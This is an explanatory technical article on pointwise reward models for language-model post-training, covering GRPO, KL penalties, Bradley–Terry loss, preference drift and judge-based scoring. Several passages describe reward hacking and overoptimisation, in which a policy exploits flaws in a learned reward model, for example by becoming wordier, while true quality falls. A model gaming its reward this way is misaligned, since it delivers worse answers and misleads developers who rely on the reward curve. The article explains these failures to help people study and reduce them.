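# Pointwise reward models as training signals for language models

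## What a pointwise reward model is and where it enters training

A pointwise reward model takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. This score doesn't depend on any other response to the same prompt. Developers use the scores to train language models. The language model writes some responses, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses like the high-scoring ones more often. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it has tried.

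### The training loop

A chatbot begins as a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model can continue text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions, and it may respond to a question with only a list of further questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the classic outline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

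The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model could score anything the language model wrote. In this stage the language model is called the *policy*. A frozen copy from the start of the stage, here the fine-tuned model, is called the *reference policy*, and developers use it to measure how far training has moved the policy.

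Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example prompt. In a training step with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy samples several responses to such a prompt, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. If it samples four, one might offer five concrete suggestions, two might be competent but generic, and one might list three ideas and stop. The reward model receives the prompt with one response at a time and returns 8, 6, 6 and 4 (invented numbers, on a scale of 1 to 10). The average is 6, so the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make the response that scored 8 more probable and the one that scored 4 less probable. The two that scored 6 don't push the weights in either direction. The four responses form a *group*, and each response's *advantage* is its score minus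 the group's average, up to a rescaling.

Groups are larger in practice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled 64 to train its mathematics model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO computes a response's advantage entirely by comparing it with the others in its group, so a small group gives an unreliable baseline. When training its open model on human preferences, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) sampled 8 responses to each of 512 prompts per round. All 4,096 responses had to be scored before the next round could begin, which is faster than any team of people could work.

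The policy receives only the number. If the first response scored 8 because the reward model favours long responses, the update makes the policy wordier, and nothing else in the training loop corrects the mistake.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise scoring

Reward models differ in how many responses they take at once. A pairwise model takes two responses to the same prompt and judges which is better. A listwise model takes the whole set of candidates and returns a ranking or a set of scores. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, point out that these scores can change when the set changes. A pointwise model scores one response at a time, so the score doesn't depend on the other candidates.

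The score can come from three kinds of scorer. A *scalar reward model* is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. A *judge*, or generative reward model, is a language model that writes an evaluation and gives a score at the end. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that a judge checks the response against. Rubrics are often specific to one prompt. For the career question, one criterion could be "offers exactly five ideas".

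The usual argument for pointwise scoring is that it takes less computation. A policy update needs one number per response, but a pairwise comparison only identifies the better of two responses. The straightforward way to turn comparisons into scores is to compare every response with every other and count wins, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ responses. The lay summary of *IRPM* gives the example of 100 candidate answers, which need 100 calls to the reward model with pointwise scoring and 4,950 with all-pairs comparison. The gap is narrower at the group sizes used in actual training runs, but still large, with 28 comparisons for a group of 8 and 2,016 for a group of 64.

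Comparing responses in pairs doesn't require running every pair. Song and colleagues describe a knockout tournament that needs roughly $n \log n$ comparisons, and a scheme that needs only about $n$ because it compares each response with a single sampled reference. They add that nobody had explicitly measured how much this shortcut reduces quality. *Step 3.5 Flash* similarly compares each response with one fixed reference answer.

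Calls also differ in how much compute they take. A scalar model needs one pass over the text, whereas a judge may write a page of reasoning first. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues contain between 7 and 20 criteria. If each criterion takes a separate judge call, scoring a group of 16 responses needs between 112 and 320 calls, while comparing every pair needs 120. Pointwise scoring therefore saves compute when the scorers are of the same type, and saves more as the number of candidates grows, but it can take more compute than pairwise comparison when the scorers differ.

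### What the training maximises

The loop has a compact mathematical statement. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response that the policy samples for it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The distributions $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$ are the probabilities of all possible responses to $x$ under the policy and the reference policy. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the average score over prompts and the policy's own responses.

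The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over many responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly drift is penalized.

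A small example shows the trade-off between the reward and the penalty. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. Without a penalty, the best policy always answers A. With $\beta=0.5$, always answering A gives an objective of $1-0.5\ln 2\approx 0.65$. The maximum is about 0.72, reached by answering A 88% of the time, so the penalty keeps some probability on B even though its reward is 0.

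The KL penalty holds the policy back from what the reward model scores highest because the scores are estimates. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward at every token to limit overoptimisation, in which pushing the score further makes the responses worse. Their main models also had a third term, which kept the policy good at predicting ordinary text and reduced the declines in its performance on public benchmarks. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss function instead, with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, and the final stage of *Step 3.5 Flash* used 0.001. Comparing these two values does not show which run allowed more drift, because $\beta$ trades KL divergence against reward, and the reward's units can differ between runs.

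Some recent work on mathematics omits the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which checks answers with a rule-based program, also omits it. Omitting it is easier to defend when a program checks the answer than when a learned model estimates quality.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Developers want responses that are in fact good, but the $r$ in the formula is a model's estimate of how good they are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use separate symbols for the two. The *gold reward* $r(x,y)$ encodes what people prefer, and nobody observes it directly. Training maximises the *proxy reward* $\hat r(x,y)$, which comes from a model that they fit to a limited number of comparisons. They also express the drift penalty as a constraint, maximising the expected proxy reward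 while keeping the KL divergence at or below a limit $K$. A small $K$ restricts drift, as a large $\beta$ does.

Because the gold reward can't be observed directly, it is hard to tell when the proxy has gone wrong. To study this problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised a policy against each proxy. Since the gold standard was itself a model, they could score the policy with it as often as they liked. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Aouad and colleagues use the same design with newer models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to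 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

These experiments assume more consistent labels than people give. Gao and colleagues' gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the better one, whereas the contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A gold model also misses some flaws in responses, and a small model trained on its labels may well miss them too. Both scores would then rise together, and the experiment would not reveal the problem. In practice, the gold reward is whatever stronger evaluation a developer can afford, such as human raters or a better judge. It has to stay out of training, because a policy trained on an evaluation can learn its flaws too.

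### When a learned reward is needed

Some tasks need no estimate. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a test suite on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a learned model is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit (reward hacking). Such a checker is also pointwise, since it scores one response at a time. Gunjal and colleagues treat it as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, "matches the correct answer".

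Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a program can check. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. The career question is of the first kind, and no program can test whether five ideas would restore someone's enthusiasm. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about fiction and roleplay, where quality has several interacting dimensions that are hard to specify completely.

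The line between the two kinds of task is not sharp. *Step 3.5 Flash* tested a language model in place of a standard answer-matching program for checking answers to science and mathematics problems, and results were 2.0% better on average over 450 training steps. The full system uses rule-based checkers for code, logic and instruction following, pairwise comparison with a reference for open-ended requests, and a rubric judge for research reports. Even a perfect checker measures only correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may also want to reward style or a suitable length, and must still decide how much each should count.

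### A short history

The practice began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach agents behaviour that people could recognise but not easily demonstrate, such as a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough. They asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, so even this early reward model scored single behaviours after learning from judgments about pairs. Five years later InstructGPT applied the method to general instruction following, and human raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter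 GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. In 2024 *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which replaced that network with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Rubrics come from educational measurement, and according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), they were used until 2023 mainly to evaluate language models. In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues used them as rewards and reported relative gains over direct 1–10 scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain is less reliable evidence, because the judge model that supplied the training rewards also graded the answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that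 DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for its V4 series. Instead, the policy also acts as the judge, using rubrics to grade responses, and is trained on both tasks at once.

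## Training a scalar reward model from preference comparisons

To train a scalar reward model, the developer samples two responses to the same prompt, typically from the reference policy, and an annotator picks the better one. For the career question, the annotator might prefer five concrete suggestions to five generic ones. The developer then fits a model to many such choices so that it tends to give the preferred response the higher score.

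### The Bradley–Terry loss

In the standard form, the added output layer is a linear layer that replaces the one that predicts the next token and converts the model's final internal representation of the prompt and response into the score (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *RRC*).

If $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the other one, the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice the probability

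$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of this probability:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the other a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts this choice with probability 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.70. When the two scores are equal, the model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 whichever one the annotator chooses.

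The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs on which the model disagrees with the annotator therefore change the model most, and in some of those pairs the annotator was wrong.

### Why the scores have no common zero

The loss depends only on a difference, so it leaves something undetermined. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt alone, and define a second reward model $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For any pair of responses to $x$,

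$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=r(x,y_w)+c(x)-r(x,y_l)-c(x)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

The two models have the same loss on every pair. If the scores in the example were 12.0 and 10.5, the predicted preference would still be 0.82 and the loss 0.20. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives this proof and adds that the ranking of responses within each prompt is also unchanged. No number of comparisons within a prompt can distinguish $r$ from $r'$.

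A poem that scores 3.0 is therefore not necessarily a better answer to its prompt than a piece of career advice that scores 2.0. A score of zero doesn't separate good responses from bad ones either. GRPO isn't affected, because subtracting the group's average also removes $c(x)$. The problem arises when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every response that scores above 1.5 as training data, or by treating a rise in average reward as progress when the mix of prompts has changed.

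In practice, a reward model's average score for a prompt isn't arbitrary, because one network computes all the scores and what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much useful information these averages hold. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a 2023 NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six reward models select the top 30% of all responses. The selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained only on comparisons, so their average scores held useful information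 even though the training loss didn't require it.

Score thresholds are less dependable. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35% in the other half, but 46 to 60% in the later dataset HelpSteer2. Better responses in HelpSteer2 may account for part of the increase. However, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. A developer who needs a threshold should use some human labels to reset it whenever the prompts change.

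Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the level, because $c(x_1)$ and $c(x_2)$ don't cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons improved reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. The benefit shrank when the responses were diverse. These comparisons are also awkward for annotators, who have to decide, for example, whether a poem answers its request better than a list of ideas answers another.

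Labels on single responses avoid that question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response both an average quality and a spread. With the spread added, comparisons fix neither the level nor the scale, so the paper proposes also learning the probabilities that each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and that it exceeds a high one. These give two equations for the two unknowns. *WildReward* (2026) trains a model to predict ordered levels of user satisfaction from real conversations, and reports that its scores are more comparable across prompts than those of conventional reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included the 8-billion-parameter version in their HelpSteer test, where the responses it selected averaged 3.24, no better than those of the six other models.

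### Ratings and attributes

Another way to fix the level is to train on absolute ratings directly. The model then minimises the squared error between its score and the human rating $h$. Write $e_j=r_j-h_j$ for the error on response $j$ and $\bar e$ for the average error over the $n$ responses to one prompt. The loss for that prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}$$

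The first part measures errors in the differences between the responses' scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change it. The second part penalises error in the overall level of the prompt's scores, so regression does determine $c(x)$.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what the second term contributes by training small reward models with and without it on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. When selecting responses across held-out prompts, the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) chose ones that people had rated 0.118 points higher if it was trained with the term. Without the term, it was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%. In a second experiment, on pairs from HelpSteer2, the term improved both selection and ranking. These results give developers a clear reason to train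 on ratings if they want to filter data across prompts, but a weaker one if they want to use GRPO, which uses only differences within a prompt.

Ratings also need a shared standard. Two annotators may agree that one response is better than another, but one rates it 3 and the other 4. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2* because they considered it impractical to hold human and AI annotators to a common scale.

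A single rating can also hide why a response did badly. The HelpSteer dataset therefore includes separate ratings for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, learned from such ratings and combined its attribute scores into one output. A developer can then see which attribute lowered a score, but someone has to decide how much each one counts. A plain average, for example, gives verbosity the same weight as correctness.

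Attribute ratings are scarce because people produce them slowly and language models often produce poor ones. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines them with comparisons, which are more plentiful. Its reward model has one shared network with two output layers. One layer returns a single score and learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other returns a score for each attribute and learns by regression. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. When the researchers optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, the joint model raised the gold reward more than either a model trained on comparisons alone or two separately trained models with averaged scores. The single-score layer did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute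 scores. This suggests that the attribute ratings helped mainly by improving the shared network, and that a developer can train on them without choosing weights for the final score.

### The quality of the comparisons

Liu and colleagues found little benefit in more elaborate losses. Among the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward models they compared, an earlier Skywork model had the best average, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They checked this for only one family of models, but their own work also supports this finding, since they kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and changed the data.

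Public comparison data contains many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels ranges from small to nearly 50%, the point at which labels carry no information. The effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose people prefer one response 82% of the time, and a fifth of all labels are flipped at random. The labels then favor that response 69% of the time, and the best-fitting score difference falls from 1.5 to 0.8. The ranking stays the same, and the model can still learn it from enough pairs. But if annotators in a hurry tend to choose the longer response, the errors consistently favor length, and the model learns that bias more precisely with more data.

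*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which studies chatbots built for entertaining conversation, offers some evidence that scattered disagreement among annotators does limited harm in training. Three annotators labelled each pair, and the researchers trained models either on unanimous pairs only or on one randomly chosen label per pair. The noisier data still produced useful models, but test sets with a single label per pair couldn't reliably distinguish trained models from baselines. A small budget for repeated labels is therefore better spent on the test set. The result concerns how engaging a response is, and the researchers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

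The largest recent gains came from curating preference data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs, which the researchers used to find where the current reward model was wrong. They then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool and had language models label them, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The second stage, which involved no people, kept pairs whose labels agreed with the reward models from the first stage and sent many of the others to language models for a new judgment.

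The best model trained on this data has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven tests of how well reward models rank responses. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%, and ArmoRM averaged 67.4%. Flipping the labels on some of the discarded pairs and adding them back raised the new model's average to 88.6%, which means many of those pairs were usable but had reversed labels.

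The researchers also tested the steps separately. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model. In a single round of curation, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and filtering by people added 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points. Giving them written guidelines for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and also giving them search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. These are gains in ranking accuracy, and a reward model that ranks better on a benchmark doesn't always train a better policy.

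A developer can also keep every pair and count some more than others. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) gave each comparison a weight, trained a reward model, and calculated how a small change in each weight would have altered the loss on a few thousand trusted comparisons. They lowered the weights of pairs that had raised this loss and repeated the process. They trained on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people vote between chatbot responses. With equal weights, the loss on held-out science, mathematics and coding comparisons was 0.66, barely below the 0.69 of a model that scores every response the same. Learned weights reduced it to 0.56. Adding 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones improved on the human data alone only when the researchers weighted the pairs, and the weighted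 mixture gave the best result. Because the method judges labels by the trusted comparisons, errors in those comparisons pass into the weights.

Improving the quality of preference comparisons is worth the effort partly because collecting more of them gives diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues found that the gain a policy can achieve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

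### When preferences drift

Few developers describe how they collect human labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Reflection AI described its methods in unusual detail for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters released in November 2026.

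According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), annotators compared each response with a fixed alternative and rated it from 1 to 5 on nine attributes. Five people labelled each pair, and the final label was the mean rating of the three who agreed most. For example, if the five ratings for tone were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, the label would be 4.3, whereas the mean of all five is 3.2. This protects the label from careless annotators, but it also discards a minority who may simply have different taste, so annotators appear to agree more than they do.

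The nine ratings mostly rose and fell together. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, found one dominant "quality" factor that had a 0.95 correlation with overall preference. This supports the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single number can represent how good a response is. However, the correlation probably comes largely from pairs with a large gap in quality, whereas late in training a policy's responses to one prompt are often close in quality.

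Reflection collected new labels every two weeks on the latest model version's responses to 200–300 prompts. As the model improved, the attributes that decided people's preferences changed. At first "coverage", meaning whether a response dealt with every part of the request in enough depth, mattered most. Later coverage mattered less and "focus", meaning the absence of tangents, filler and repetition, mattered more. The model's improvement could explain this shift. Weak models often leave out part of the answer, so completeness separates good responses from bad ones until nearly every response is complete, and then the main difference is padding. A change in the annotators' standards would produce the same pattern in the data.

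Reflection used the labels to calibrate judges that write out their verdicts, but the shift in preferences matters at least as much for a scalar model that stays frozen during training. Suppose the early comparisons trained the model to weight coverage at 0.7 and focus at 0.3, but people's later choices reflect the opposite weights. Response A rates 5 for coverage and 3 for focus, and response B rates 4 and 5. The frozen model scores A at 4.4 and B at 4.3, so the update favours A. Under the later weights, A scores 3.6 and B scores 4.7. The reward model keeps pushing the policy towards longer and more exhaustive answers after people have stopped wanting them, and the reward curve doesn't reveal the problem.

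*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why collecting more of the original data may not solve this. A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly fits best on the kind of responses in its training set, which came from the starting policy. Even with unlimited comparisons of such responses, the best fit for them generally differs from the best fit for the responses the policy writes now.

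Their remedy reuses the old labels. They pause training, give more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce, refit the reward model and continue. They also reset the KL penalty so that it measures drift from the current policy. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the policy from ordinary training won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model. One refit raised this to 71.4% and a second to 73.6%. Much of the gain may come from the new KL penalty. In a separate test with one random seed, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method with one refit reached 68.6%. To keep the weights stable, the researchers also flattened them so heavily that a response a million times more likely under the current policy would count only about 1% more.

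Reweighting the early data helps little if it contains few pairs of complete answers that differ in focus. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's new responses, but sorts them into good and bad using the reward model's own scores, so a mistaken preference for coverage could reinforce itself. Finding out which of the new responses people prefer requires new human labels. A round of 250 pairs, the size Reflection used, is enough to check for large drops in agreement between the reward model and people. At a measured agreement of 75%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a 10-point drop from one round to the next would be visible, but a 2-point drop would not.

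## Getting a score from a judge that writes its verdict

A judge writes an evaluation and has no output layer that returns a number. The training system therefore has to take a score from the text or from the probabilities the judge assigned to its possible grades.

### From a written evaluation to a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a grade in a fixed format and read it off. Song and colleagues prompt their judge to write a critique and then a grade from 0 to 10, with a description of what each range of grades means. In one of their examples, a response to a multiple-choice question about a photon's wavelength starts with the correct option, then multiplies by the frequency where it should divide, and ends with the wrong option. The critique points out both the error and the contradiction, and the grade is 2.0. A C++ function that works but uses a constant some compilers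 lack gets 7.5. The grades can largely be predicted from the critiques. When GPT-5 read 2,000 critiques and guessed the grades, its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real ones.

Judges that write a grade often give two responses the same one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges grade pairs from RewardBench, a test set of about 3,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better. On a 9-point scale, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. A 99-point scale reduced Llama's ties to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%, so a finer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. Ties matter in GRPO because two responses with the same score get the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them.

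The probabilities behind the grade hold more information. Before a judge writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and the expected grade is the average weighted by these probabilities:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{g} g\,p(g\mid x,y)$$

Suppose a judge grading on a 5-point scale gives response A a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives response B chances of 30%, 60% and 10% for the same grades. If the system takes the most likely written grade, both responses get a 4, but their expected grades are 4.2 and 3.8.

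Wang, Zhang and Choi found the expected grade more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, tests and prompt formats. On RewardBench, using the expected grade raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined expected grades with a finer scale and compared the resulting grades with the same judge's pairwise verdicts. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of pairs on which grades and verdicts conflicted fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. The paper counts a tied grade as a conflict whenever the pairwise verdict has a winner, so part of this drop probably comes from breaking ties.

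Taking the expected grade works less well for a judge that reasons before it grades. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, the spread of its grade probabilities shrank by more than half, because the explanation had largely determined the grade. The expected grade is then close to the written one. The judge could still have written a different explanation, and a developer can only measure that uncertainty by sampling several.

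The third method does this by having the judge evaluate the same response several times, with some randomness, and averaging the grades. Suppose four evaluations of one response give 7, 8, 7 and 6, which average 7.0, and four of another give 7, 7, 6 and 6, which average 6.5. A single evaluation of each could easily have given both responses a 7. With whole-number grades from 1 to 10, averaging $k$ evaluations allows $9k+1$ different scores, which is 73 for eight evaluations.

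Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge tied on 8.2% of test pairs with one evaluation per response, 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 79.6% and then 81.4%, though eight evaluations require eight times as much judging as one. They count a tie as half correct, so resolving ties explains less than 4 points of the 4.2-point gain, even if every resolved tie was ranked correctly. Averaging the evaluations must therefore also have corrected some wrong rankings.

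In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge, for repeated sampling. They trained it to write principles for each prompt, then a critique based on them, then whole-number grades. Each sample has new principles, so samples differ in their criteria as well as their strictness. Summing the grades from 8 samples raised the judge's overall benchmark score from 67.9 to 70.6, but going to 32 samples added only 0.4 points. Using a scalar model of the same size to pick out the more trustworthy half of the 32 evaluations raised the score to 72.8. Principles helped only after training or selection. GPT-4o did slightly worse with principles it had written itself, but improved when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct grades.

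### What preference data leave out

Most of the data available for training a judge are comparisons. They record which of two responses was preferred, but not whether the two deserve 8 and 6 or 5 and 3. If a judge reads only the preferred response and writes a 7, the data can't be used to check that grade.

DeepSeek-GRM usually avoids the problem by reading all the responses to a prompt together. Its training reward is +1 if the best response gets the highest grade and −1 otherwise. Its developers call it pointwise because it gives each response its own grade, but that grade can depend on the other responses it reads. When it reads only one response, the reward requires an absolute label for the grade to match.

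The Bradley–Terry loss used to train scalar models can't be applied directly to a judge that writes its grade, because the grade is sampled text and the loss can't be differentiated through it. Reinforcement learning can train the judge instead, but it needs a reward for every evaluation the judge writes, including evaluations of a single response.

### IRPM: contrast with the other response's grades

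Song and colleagues' method, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), gets this reward by comparing grades after the judge has written them. For each pair in the training data, the judge evaluates the preferred response four times and the rejected response four times, and never sees the two together. Let $s_i^c$ be the grades of the preferred (chosen) response and $s_j^r$ those of the rejected one, with averages $\bar s^{\,c}$ and $\bar s^{\,r}$. In the version that worked best, the rewards are

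$$R_i^c=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s_i^c>\bar s^{\,r}+\delta\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_j^r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s_j^r<\bar s^{\,c}-\delta\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a further −0.5 for an evaluation in the wrong format. The margin $\delta$ is 0 when annotators called the preferred response "better" and 1 when they called it "much better". Song and colleagues dropped pairs with weaker preferences, which left about 21,000.

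Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 6.5 and 5.5. With $\delta=0$, the first three evaluations of the preferred response earn +1, and the fourth earns −1. For the rejected response, only the evaluation that gave it a 7 earns −1. GRPO then computes advantages separately for each response, so each evaluation is compared only with other evaluations of the same response. For the preferred response, the first three evaluations get an advantage of 0.58 each, and the fourth gets −1.73.

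A reward based more directly on Bradley–Terry failed. It gave each evaluation of the preferred response the average of $\sigma(s_i^c-s_j^r)$ over the rejected response's grades. If those grades are all 4, an evaluation that gives the preferred response an 8 earns 0.982 and one that gives it a 9 earns 0.993. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so even this small difference can produce a full-sized update. The judge therefore kept learning to widen the gap between grades that were already in the right order, its grades spread towards the ends of the scale, and training collapsed. With the ±1 reward, both evaluations earn the same amount, and if all four evaluations earn the same amount, there is no update.

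IRPM started from Qwen3-32B and raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 79.6% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer notices small errors and is not swayed by attractive style. Accuracy also rose from 85.2% to 87.3% on RewardBench, and from 68.9% to 74.6% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size, trained on the same pairs as IRPM, reached 74.3% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

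### PaTaRM: graded rewards and criteria for each task

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PaTaRM*, arrived at nearly the same reward. Each evaluation is again compared with the average grade of the other response, but a correct one earns more if the gap is large:

$$R_i^c=\mathbb{1}\big[s_i^c>\bar s^{\,r}\big]\,f\big(s_i^c-\bar s^{\,r}\big),\qquad R_j^r=\mathbb{1}\big[s_j^r<\bar s^{\,c}\big]\,f\big(\bar s^{\,c}-s_j^r\big)$$

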